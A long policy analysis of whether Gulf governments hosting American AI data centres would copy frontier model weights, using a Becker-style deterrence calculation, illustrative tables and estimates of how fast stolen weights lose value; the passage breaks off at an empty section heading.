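# Would Gulf governments risk their relations with the United States to steal frontier AI model weights?

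## Model weights, the Gulf data centres and what host-state theft would mean

Since 2025 American technology companies have been building large data centres for artificial intelligence in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, in partnership with firms that the two governments or their senior figures control. The data centres will run American AI models on many thousands of advanced chips, and critics fear that a host government could copy the models' weights. The usual reply is that the Gulf monarchies depend on Washington for military protection, for the chips themselves and for much of their investment, and would be foolish to risk all that to steal a model. Whether this is right depends on how much the weights are worth, what a government could lose by taking them and how likely the theft is to be discovered. Those in turn depend on what the weights are, where they are stored and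 who could get access to them.

### What a thief would get

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, which developers call weights. RAND, an American research institute, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of a model. When someone types a question, the computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights through a huge number of multiplications and additions to produce the first fragment of the answer. It then repeats the calculation for each fragment that follows. To set the weights, the developer starts from random values, has the model predict pieces of text, and after each round shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors.

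Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) observe in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that training an advanced model can take billions of dollars in computing time, data preparation and salaries, yet the finished weights fit into a few terabytes. The money goes towards finding good values for the weights, while the file stores only the final values. Its size depends on how many weights there are and how precisely each one is stored. Two trillion weights at two bytes each take up four terabytes, however many chips were used to train the model.

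Patel and colleagues add that a holder can use the weights without understanding the methods that produced them. To run the model at all, however, the holder needs chips with enough memory, software that fits the model's design, electricity, and engineers to keep the system working. A few dozen top-end chips may be enough for a single running copy, but serving a country's ministries or a paying public would need thousands. The thief also doesn't get the training data, the research team or next year's model, so the stolen copy falls behind as the developer improves its models.

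Most governments would struggle to get the chips to run a stolen model, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia are better placed. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), Washington approved the sale in 2025 of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two local companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Either government could therefore run a stolen model at home, though on hardware that it holds with American permission.

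### The sites in late 2026

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the UAE-US AI Campus, though the two projects often go by one name. The campus is a master plan for a site of about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi, with room for up to five gigawatts of data centres. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the first gigawatt at full load would use nearly triple the electricity that all existing Emirati data centres now draw, and the rest of the campus is still only planned.

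President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus, several American companies help operate it, and only American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres) and approved cloud providers may use its computing capacity. The partners in Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

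Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the campus's landlord, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. One G42 subsidiary, Khazna, builds and runs data centres, and another, Core42, rents out computing power. Patel and colleagues, writing in May 2025, described Microsoft as G42's biggest customer, with 1.5 billion dollars invested and a seat on the board. They also reported that the deal behind the campus set a quota of 500,000 top-end Nvidia chips a year, of which G42 would keep a fifth and American companies would take the rest. G42's share would be several times what Washington approved for it in 2025, but the split still means that G42's own machines would run alongside those of its tenants, perhaps in the same buildings.

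For most of 2026, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate were expected to start running soon. The building contractor said that the structures were up and the mechanical and electrical work was well under way, in a statement carried by Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In May, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that the capacity would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By August, two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and installation was going on inside, according to Greg Jasmin, a Khazna executive. He told Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that customers would take over capacity before the end of the year. El Colombiano's undated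 *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the phase as almost finished.

In late October, The National reported that it was still unclear how far the work had got. A month later, its *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) described the campus as planned and said it "will house" Stargate UAE. No one appears to have announced since then that the capacity is in service. The first phase was most likely close to completion at the end of November 2026 but not yet in service.

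The rest of the campus may not be built as the presidents announced it. Reuters reported on 11 September 2026 that Emirati officials were revising the plan after the Iran war, in which Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Four of its six sources, all anonymous, said that the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering air defences and underground halls, and two people said that facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The first phase would continue at its present site, near an air base that hosts American troops, with some added protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were under continuous review, so it denied a delay more clearly than a redesign. Reuters could not establish how close the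 authorities were to a new master plan.

If the plan does change, the scattered sites would suit answering users' questions better than training new models, because, as The National notes, large training runs work best when the chips sit close together. A developer that served the same model from six sites would also have to keep copies of its weights at all six, each with its own guards, technicians and air-defence crews.

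Saudi Arabia has no single site as well known as the UAE's. It is building through Humain, an AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain began in 2025 with plans for 500 megawatts of Nvidia equipment and another 500 megawatts from AMD over five years, and a $5 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business for an "AI Zone" on Amazon's platforms. Patel and colleagues found that Saudi capacity was more scattered than the UAE's and dominated by American hyperscalers, and could not yet tell how far Humain would be a cloud provider and how far a model developer. The company now aims for more than six gigawatts by 2034. Its latest addition, according to The National, is an 84-megawatt project with Nvidia announced in October 2026. Humain's access to chips is narrower than G42's because it depends on a licence that Washington can revoke, while the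 UAE has a standing status in the export rules.

Qatar plays a smaller part. EnterpriseAM reports that every Gulf state is building its own AI infrastructure, but Qatar's clearer role is as an investor. Its sovereign fund, the QIA, is among the known backers of the AI developer Anthropic.

### Whether frontier weights will be there

Frontier models are among the most capable in existence at a given time. The fear that they could be stolen in the Gulf would be groundless if their weights never left the United States.

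The campus's stated purposes suggest that some model weights will have to be moved there. In its announcement, the Commerce Department described American companies offering "latency-friendly services" (services with little delay) to the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. A chip can compute a model's answers only if the weights are in its memory. Sending the questions to a data centre in Virginia instead would leave the chips in Abu Dhabi idle. So once OpenAI serves customers from Stargate UAE, it will very probably keep the weights of at least one of its models there.

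It is less clear which model's weights would be in the Gulf. A developer can place last year's system abroad and keep its best one at home, or offer the best one in the Gulf only to some customers. Ellison, a partner in the project, was describing what the site could do, so his remark is poor evidence of what OpenAI has agreed to put there. Patel and colleagues expected the campus to train models as well as run them for users. That would expose more, because a site that trains a frontier model holds its weights before anyone outside the developer has used it. The first gigawatt is all in one place and could plausibly be used for training, but a dispersed second phase would be less suited to it.

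Outsiders do not know which models OpenAI or anyone else will store in Abu Dhabi, whether any of them will be at the frontier, how the contracts divide control of the machines between G42 and its American partners, or whose employees will have access to the machines. The same uncertainty applies to the older American cloud sites in the region, such as Amazon's. The case for worrying about theft therefore rests on inferring from the data centres' purpose that they hold or will hold model weights. That inference is strong for weights in general but weaker for frontier weights.

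### What counts as host-state theft

Host-state theft here means the copying of model weights by the government that hosts the data centre, by people acting for that government, or by a third party it knowingly lets in. Such a government has advantages over an ordinary spy because it polices the territory, writes the laws that bind the operator, and has a say in who may live and work in the country.

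Gulf governments face a similar risk with their own data. They have been discussing "digital embassies", servers that would hold their state data on foreign soil, where the host might look at it. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it, which he calls the "panopticon effect". Under a treaty-like arrangement, Estonia keeps copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet for its own data abroad. The public record does not show whether the American tenants in Abu Dhabi have similar protection.

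The definition excludes several related offences, including smuggling chips onward to China and renting computing power to someone who uses it for harm. The Commerce Department's announcement dealt mainly with these two, through measures against diversion and checks on customers. A foreign intelligence service that broke into an Emirati data centre without the government's knowledge would have committed theft, but not host-state theft, though Washington might find it hard to tell the difference. The definition also excludes distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios both described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as "stealing" in July 2026. But a distiller needs only the model's output,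 which any customer can get, and ends up with an imitation, whereas someone who holds the weights has the model itself.

Cases that fit the definition of host-state theft differ in who decides to steal and why, so an argument that rules out one may not rule out another. The standard case is covert copying by a state service on orders from the top. Here the government weighs gain against loss and expects to stay hidden, so analysing its incentives works well.

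Fear of Washington restrains a thief only as far as the ruler controls his own people, so it is a weaker deterrent when a contractor or faction acts without clear orders. An official may want to please a superior, or a technician may have a buyer. The ruler then bears the risk to the American relationship without having chosen it. If the state had no part in the theft, it is ordinary insider theft, but it becomes host-state theft once the state knowingly keeps and uses the copy. The UAE would find that distinction hard to defend in public, because the man who controls the company on the site also advises the president on national security.

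A host government might also give a third state access to the weights in return for payment or favour, even if it did not want them for itself. The loss to the United States could then be far greater than if the copy had stayed in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. American critics have China in mind, partly because of G42's past dealings with the Chinese technology company Huawei.

The remaining form of theft is open seizure, in which a government in a crisis takes over a data centre and everything in it, either because relations with Washington have collapsed or because a war seems to demand it. Deterrence might not work, since a state that has already lost American protection has little left to lose, but the developer would probably have some warning and could remove or erase its models. Seizure is still unlikely, but it seems less hypothetical than it did before 2026, because Iranian drones have since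 hit data centres in the region and the plans that Reuters described would put air defences around them.

On 15 November 2026 the UAE and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and seven other partners. The signatories call it essential to protect sensitive AI technology from theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Saudi Arabia is not listed among those present. The text sets out a common understanding, and the published accounts mention no penalty for a signatory that breaks it.

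According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, no theft of model weights by a host state or anyone else had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. No case appears to have come to light since, although a little-publicised one from early 2026 could have been missed. These arguments therefore can't be tested against known thefts. The lack of cases is mildly reassuring at best, because a covert copy leaves the original in place and the victim may never learn of it. A developer that did learn of it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. More importantly, the Gulf sites have barely opened. Their hosts have had little chance to steal frontier weights, so their restraint so far is no evidence of what they would do given a real opportunity.

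## The deterrence argument and the break-even calculation

People who think host-state theft unlikely usually say that the Gulf governments have too much to lose. Spelled out, their argument needs five premises:

1. The host depends on the United States for things that it could not easily get elsewhere.
2. If the host copied a model's weights, Washington would find out.
3. Washington would conclude that the host had done it, rather than an outside spy or a dishonest employee.
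4. Washington would then punish the host.
5. The punishment would cost the host more than the weights had gained it.

A government that was sure of all five premises would leave the weights alone. Nobody can be that sure, but deterrence can work without certainty, because a strong premise can make up for a weak one. A host that expected a 90% chance of getting away with the theft might still hold back if the punishment would ruin it. The question is therefore how likely blame and punishment must be to deter the host, given what it stands to gain and lose.

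### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

Supporters of the Gulf deals mostly imply this argument without stating it, and they mostly have chips in mind. In July 2025, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI policy when Washington agreed the deals, responded to fears that chips would end up in China by saying, "I know that our Gulf state partners will honour our security agreement" (The National, 2025). That May, he had called diversion a problem "easily addressed" with a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach (The National, 2025). At Davos in January 2026, he described the latest AI computers as "giant mainframes" that are hard to move and "easy to inspect and validate" (The National, 2026). These remarks support the premise about detection only for hardware, because an inspector who counts the racks in Abu Dhabi can confirm that the chips are still there but not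 whether anyone has copied a file.

In March 2026 Sacks called the concerns "bogus" for a different reason, saying he did not think Iran would be bombing the UAE's data centres if they were serving China (The National, 2026). The attacks suggest that Iran sees the UAE as aligned with the United States, but they are weak evidence about whether a US-aligned government would copy a model for its own use.

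Other supporters appeal to trust or shared interest. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, spoke at Davos of "a partnership built on trust". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has dismissed fears about the Gulf deals as "naïve", according to RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms*. In a UAE Embassy statement, Ambassador Al Otaiba promised a "Gold Standard" for securing "AI models, chips, data and access". The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, has published the argument that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown a clear preference for American technology by investing in it. These are reasons to expect good behaviour, but they are not deterrents, which matter only if loyalty might fail.

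There is better evidence that the UAE depends on the United States. In late 2024, four American researchers interviewed Emirati officials and toured a G42 data centre for *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. One government strategist told them, "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S." G42 said it had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion to satisfy Washington, although one representative admitted that much of it had already lost value. The officials wanted American chips, and the Emirati government paid the travel costs of some of the delegation, so they could be expected to profess loyalty. The scrapped equipment is firmer evidence because it shows that American pressure has already changed what G42 does, at some cost to the company.

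Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, two sceptics of the deals, state the threat most clearly. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025), they call the power to cut off future export licences Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years before they need replacing. Kody McKinley, a former special operations soldier, argues similarly in *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that American cloud and chip contracts create dependencies that give Washington "real veto power when security lines are crossed", though he also calls the leverage fragile.

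Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accept that Gulf governments depend on the United States but doubt that this is enough to keep the models safe. They think Washington should make a deal only if the host reliably supplies the information needed to spot a breach. In a companion essay, *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), they write that no amount of access to American technology or investment will make the UAE and Saudi Arabia fully trustworthy, and that both have spied on American citizens.

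Two researchers doubt that Washington could prevent or detect a theft. Before the 2025 deals, Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, added that American intelligence has less ability to investigate and prevent theft there. Both were discussing theft by adversaries such as China, but their point applies more strongly to a Gulf government, which also controls the local police.

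### The break-even condition

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that the United States should judge partners by their incentives and interests rather than by whether they are democracies. The economist Gary Becker had provided a method for doing that in 1968, in an essay about ordinary crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the essay, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other way. Criminals, on this view, have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ in their benefits and costs. Becker writes the value of an offence to the offender as

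EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the crime, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U a function that turns money into satisfaction. Convicted offenders pay f but keep Y. That fits stolen weights well, since Washington could never be certain of recovering every copy.

For a government that cares only about expected money, the same reasoning gives a simple condition. Theft pays when

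sV − C > d·r·L

The theft breaks even for the host when sV − C = drL, where s is the chance that the operation succeeds, V is the value of the weights to the host, and C is the cost of the operation. On the right side, d is the chance that Washington concludes the host did it, r is the chance that Washington then punishes the host, and L is the host's loss if that happens. Any higher chance of punishment deters the theft.

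The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the weights are worth 5 billion dollars to the host, and the operation costs 100 million and has a 50 per cent chance of success. The expected gain is 0.5 × 5 − 0.1, or 2.4 billion. If punishment would cost the host 200 billion, a 1.2 per cent chance of punishment is enough to cancel the gain. If it would cost 20 billion, the chance has to be 12 per cent. Suppose also that Washington would punish the host only one time in five, even when convinced of its guilt, because it needs the host's bases or money. In the 20 billion case, Washington would then have to correctly conclude that the host was guilty 60 per cent of the time to cancel the gain.

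Changing one term at a time, starting from the 20 billion loss, shows how much each of them matters.

| Change to the starting case | Expected gain | Chance of punishment needed (d × r) | Chance of blame needed (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (V $5bn, s 0.5, C $0.1bn, r 0.2, L $20bn) | $2.4bn | 12% | 60% |
| Cost C doubles to $0.2bn | $2.3bn | 11.5% | 57.5% |
| Loss L doubles to $40bn | $2.4bn | 6% | 30% |
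| Chance of punishment r doubles to 0.4 | $2.4bn | 12% | 30% |
| Value V doubles to $10bn | $4.9bn | 24.5% | Over 100%, so nothing deters |
| Loss L rises tenfold to $200bn | $2.4bn | 1.2% | 6% |

The cost of the operation hardly matters, and making theft more expensive would deter a rich state only if the expense also made success less likely. Changing any of the other terms by the same proportion has nearly the same effect, but some terms are more uncertain than others. L, the penalty, has the widest range in this example, from one that hurts a single industry to one that endangers the whole alliance, so it affects the outcome most. V, the value of the weights, could be just as uncertain, and deterrence fails if it is large enough. In the starting case, a state that values the weights at more than 8.2 billion dollars would not be deterred even if it were certain to be blamed.

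V includes only what the host would gain from theft beyond what licensed access provides, since a government that can buy the use of a model has less reason to steal it. Becker makes the same point about burglars, who have less reason to steal when honest work pays better. Serving a frontier model from Abu Dhabi lowers V, because the host can use the model lawfully, but raises s, because the weights are on its territory.

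The chance of blame, d, also needs a correction, because Washington might blame the host for a break-in by a foreign intelligence service. If q is the chance that the host is blamed without having stolen anything, restraint lowers its chance of blame only by d − q, and the expected loss from stealing becomes (d − q)·r·L. With d at 60 per cent and q at 10 per cent, the starting case gives an expected loss of 2 billion dollars against a gain of 2.4 billion, so the theft pays. A reputation for punishing on weak evidence might look tough, but it would weaken deterrence by raising q.

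### Certainty and severity

In the formula, halving the chance of punishment and doubling its severity leaves the product unchanged. By that logic, Washington could neglect detection, which is difficult, and threaten a very severe punishment instead. Becker applied the same reasoning to criminal law. If offenders cared only about the product, a society would save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few extremely harshly.

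People with experience of the courts tend to agree with Lord Shawness, a British judge whom Becker quotes, that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." Becker also cites two early studies, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, that compared seven serious crimes, including murder, robbery and car theft, across American states. States had less crime where conviction was more likely or punishment was heavier, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. These correlations are from the 1960s and concern individual criminals, so they are only weak evidence about governments.

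Becker explained this by attitudes to risk. People who dislike risk mind a small chance of disaster more than a large chance of a modest fine with the same average loss, so making a penalty harsher deters them more than making it likelier. The reverse is true of people who enjoy risk. Becker inferred that the criminals in the data liked risk, at least at the punishments they faced. Gulf ruling families, with great wealth and power to protect, look more like people who dislike it. If so, severity would deter them better than the crime figures suggest, which helps the argument for the deals.

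The inference is not fully secure, because it assumes that a convicted offender keeps the gain. If he lost it when caught, a higher chance of conviction would make him more likely to lose the gain as well as to be punished, so he would fear it more than an equal rise in the penalty, even if he were indifferent to risk. A host that Washington caught with stolen weights would fall between these two cases, because it would still have the file but might lose the supply of chips and spare parts it needs to keep the model running for long.

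In Becker's framework, punishments differ in how much they cost the punisher. A fine costs society almost nothing, because someone else receives the money, while a prison sentence burdens taxpayers as well as the prisoner. Penalties against a Gulf state are more like prison because they would also hurt the United States. Cutting off the state's chips would take sales from American companies and strand their data centres, and the United States could lose its bases if it withdrew protection. The harsher the penalty, the less likely Washington is to impose it, so r falls as L rises. A $200 billion penalty that Washington would impose one time in fifty has an expected cost of $4 billion, the same as a $20 billion penalty imposed one time in five.

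A threat of several penalties is therefore more credible than a threat of the worst one. Suppose that, once convinced, Washington has a 50 per cent chance of choosing a mild penalty worth 2 billion dollars, a 20 per cent chance of choosing one worth 20 billion and a 2 per cent chance of choosing one worth 200 billion. The expected loss is 9 billion, so a 27 per cent chance of blame cancels the gain of 2.4 billion. McKinley proposes contracts with "snapbacks", which would make the mild penalties close to automatic. A snapback would cut a partner's computing quota as soon as restricted vendors or personnel touched the system, and restore it only after someone had verified the repair. However, a covert copy might not trigger a snapback.

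The UAE now has an A:5 designation, a favoured place in American export rules, which the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents as a sign of trust. The designation changes how the United States can use chips as leverage over the UAE. When a company must apply for a licence, American officials can punish its government by letting the application sit, but to withdraw a standing permission they have to make a decision and defend it to the American companies that lose by it.

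### Rulers, factions and mistaken odds

The formula measures gains and losses in dollars, but a ruling family may care more about staying in power than about any sum of money. The same calculation works with the family's chance of staying in power. Suppose, again for illustration, that a stolen model would raise a dynasty's chance of surviving the next decade by half a percentage point, while losing American protection would lower it by ten points. If the theft has an even chance of success, the expected gain is a quarter of a point, so a 2.5 per cent chance of losing that protection is enough to deter it. Using survival instead of dollars probably strengthens deterrence in ordinary times, because foreign protection matters more to a small, rich monarchy than one piece of software does.

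Some Gulf leaders may value the software much more highly. A foreign official told CSIS researchers that several Emirati leaders are "true believers" in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. According to the same official, Sheikh Tahnoun expects AI to be able to do any human job in the near future, with revolutionary effects on the economy and national security. The sheikh had not said this publicly, so the claim rests on one anonymous source. A ruler who believed it might think his survival depended on having the best model. But he would also want later models and a steady supply of chips, which he could get only by staying on good terms with the Americans, so his belief would raise both what he could gain from theft and what he could lose. He would have more reason to steal if he also expected Washington to shut him out at the decisive moment, because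 the stolen copy might then be the only one he ever had.

The formula also assumes a single decision-maker, and a faction acting without orders would not share all of the ruler's losses. The history gives some grounds for concern. The Washington Institute reports that Xiao, shortly before the founding of G42, concluded a deal between a firm called Pegasus and Huawei. It also links G42 to ToTok, a controversial messaging app, and to DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company. G42 has since said publicly that it cut ties with its Chinese partners. But CSIS, citing Wired, describes years of covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists that the Emirati government itself directed through DarkMatter. If that account is right, the best-known precedent was state policy rather than the work of rogue officials.

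Supporters reply that the ruler can frighten his own subordinates much more effectively than Washington can frighten him. An Emirati official who ruined the relationship with the United States could expect to be discovered and severely punished at home. The ruler has reason to keep watch as long as Washington holds him responsible for whatever happens on his territory. But that policy also raises q, the chance that an innocent host is blamed, which weakens the case for restraint unless his guards can keep other thieves out. Because power in Abu Dhabi is concentrated, with the national security adviser in charge of G42, a faction has little room to work unseen, but there may be nobody in a position to object if he approves a theft. Local law would not prevent a theft because, as Egan points out, both governments can override legislation overnight.

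Counting a single punishment also understates what a host could lose, because cooperation brings benefits every year and a host that Washington has caught once may lose all the later years as well. If the partnership is worth 2 billion dollars a year and the host values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, the benefits from next year on are worth 0.9 × 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 18 billion. If the host doubts that the partnership will last and values each year at only 70 per cent of the one before, they are worth about 4.7 billion. Part of this loss could happen without any decision in Washington, because a developer that suspects its host can stop sending its best models. If the host is certain to lose the 4.7 billion once the Americans blame it, the chance of blame needed to deter theft in the starting case falls from 60 to about 28 per cent.

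Confidence in the partnership's future is therefore itself a deterrent, but that confidence is uneven. An Emirati official complained to the CSIS researchers about constantly changing American export rules and said, "as a partner we need stability". Policy has since moved in the UAE's favour, but another administration could reverse it. The Gulf states are also trying to ensure that a break would hurt both sides. Georgia Adamson, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, said at a Carnegie event reported by Bhakta (2026) that they are trying to position themselves as indispensable partners in AI. The closer they come to that, the harder it would be for a developer to leave, and the less either penalty would deter Gulf governments.

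Finally, rulers act on the odds they believe. Becker said that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, so the formula still describes the choice if one uses the ruler's own estimates. But these may be badly wrong. If the true chance of success is 50 per cent and the true chance of blame is 70 per cent, with the other figures of the starting case unchanged, the expected gain of 2.4 billion dollars falls short of the expected loss of 2.8 billion. An intelligence service that wants permission for its plan might tell the ruler that success is 80 per cent likely and blame only 30 per cent. He would then expect a gain of 3.9 billion against a loss of 1.2 billion, and approve the theft.

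A ruler who cannot tell how well American intelligence watches his data centres may also overestimate the risk of being caught and hold back from a theft he could have got away with. Washington has an awkward choice about how much to correct him, because revealing how it would detect a theft would help a thief avoid detection. It can announce the penalties in advance without that risk.

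## What stolen weights would be worth to a Gulf government

In the break-even condition, V is the value of the weights to the host beyond what it could get lawfully. The host can estimate V for each use by comparing the stolen model with the best one it could rent, download or build. The gain is probably small for ordinary government and business work, but it could be large if the host wants something that no lawful supplier would sell, or fears that its suppliers will cut it off.

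### What the host can rent, download or build

The UAE already rents OpenAI's models for some of its most important institutions. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* gives the terms of four agreements that Abu Dhabi organisations signed with the company on 2 November 2026. ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's GPT models under a contract with OpenAI and G42. The Abu Dhabi government will use them to help officials check permit and certificate applications against the rules, starting with food imports. Mubadala, a state investment fund, will use them to analyse investments. In the fourth agreement, OpenAI and G42's subsidiary Inception42 agreed to spread frontier AI through government, business and education for five years. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026) reports that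 the announcement gave no contract sums and that OpenAI was seeking billions from Emirati state investors at the time.

ADNOC said its system would use "in-country inference infrastructure in the UAE" (inference means running a trained model to get answers), in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*. According to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership*, the infrastructure is G42's and the deal also covers help with cyber defence. Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* reports that ADNOC expects to draw up complex oilfield plans in hours instead of months. ADNOC had already given ChatGPT Enterprise to more than 40,000 employees.

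Reports of the five-year agreement differ on what it covers. It is "OpenAI's Frontier platform" in The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026), but "frontier AI" in Gulf News. OpenAI Frontier is a platform for coordinating AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and a contract to deploy it need not put OpenAI's best model in Abu Dhabi. But the food-import pilot is already under way, and its model runs on chips in Emirati data centres. At least one OpenAI model's weights are therefore very probably in the country now, whether or not Stargate UAE has opened. The companies have not disclosed which model it is or who controls the weights.

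The UAE has suppliers other than OpenAI. Inception42 signed a deal with Microsoft in July 2026 to spread AI agents through government and business while keeping data processing in the country (Zaman, 2026, *Inception42, Microsoft partner to scale agentic AI from pilots to UAE operations*). The UAE wants such agents in half of government operations within two years. Oracle installed more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in its Abu Dhabi cloud region, partly for the same purpose (Oracle, 2025). Buying from several suppliers lets a government switch to whichever has the best model, an option it wouldn't get from stealing the weights of one.

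A government that does not want to depend on a supplier can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The most capable ones now come mainly from China, where Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how far smaller states can build their own AI, estimates that it costs a state tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to set up domestic machines to run open or licensed models for its sensitive work. G42 and Humain already have much of the hardware.

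The Gulf states also build their own models. The UAE has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models and a reasoning model called K2 Think, Humain is developing Arabic-language models, and ADNOC's geological tool runs on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on more than fifty years of company data. These serve local needs that a stolen general-purpose model might not serve better, but none is a substitute for a frontier model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, list K2 Think among the national systems that build on Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are credibly on the way to building frontier models alone.

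Stealing a model could help the UAE, which has money but lacks the experience of the leading laboratories, because Emirati researchers could use it to generate training material for their own models. But a customer can do the same by distillation, so having the weights would mostly make the work easier and harder for the developer to notice.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

How long stolen weights stay useful depends on what the thief wants them for. If the developer rents the model out from its release day, the weights add nothing for ordinary purposes, because the thief could have got the same answers lawfully from the start. If the developer withholds the model, the weights stay useful until someone offers customers an equally good one, which can happen quickly. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and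 on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model built on the same groundwork, to the public. A thief who took the preview in April would have had about two months before customers everywhere could use its successor, though the public model had safeguards that the stolen copy would have lacked.

A Gulf government that insists on running a frontier model itself, out of the developer's sight, must either steal one or wait for an open-weight model that is as good. Suppose it steals a model on release day and open models catch up T months later. If having the stolen model is worth $500 million a month at first, and that value falls steadily to zero over the T months, the total is $250 million times T, or $3 billion for a lag of one year.

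The thief will not get all of that, because it takes time to set up the machines, test the model and train a few trusted people to use it. If this takes three months, the thief misses the months when the lead is greatest, and the total falls to 500 million × (T − 3)² ÷ 2T. The last column below shows the starting case of the break-even calculation with these values in place of the assumed 5 billion dollars.

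| Months until open models catch up | Value if usable at once | Value after a three-month delay | Chance of blame needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.75bn | Nothing | None |
| 6 | $1.5bn | $0.4bn | 2% |
| 12 | $3bn | $1.7bn | 19% |
| 24 | $6bn | $4.6bn | 55% |

The monthly figure is invented, but whatever its size, the value of the stolen weights falls proportionally faster than the lag. Cutting the lag from twelve months to six removes more than three quarters of the value, because the delay takes up half of those six months.

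The real lag varies with the task. Woodward and Rogoyski think that after Kimi K3 a state's fallback may be a capable general-purpose system instead of a markedly inferior one. The gap appears larger on cyber tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it six or seven times in ten.

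These scores allow a rough estimate of the lag in time. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost none eighteen months earlier. In July Kimi K3 completed slightly more than half of its own test. If the two tests were about equally hard, Kimi K3 was about half a year behind the leading models. The tests may well have differed in difficulty, and with progress this fast the 11-step gap could close quickly or not at all. But a lag of six to twelve months on cyber tasks would put the value of having the weights in the middle rows of the table, well below 5 billion dollars.

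A rich state could also wait and train its own equivalent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a model that took $1 billion of computing to train on release would take about $350 million a year later and $125 million after two years, even if chips did not improve. So a determined state can always build last year's model, as they put it, if it can find the researchers.

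### What a stolen copy cannot do

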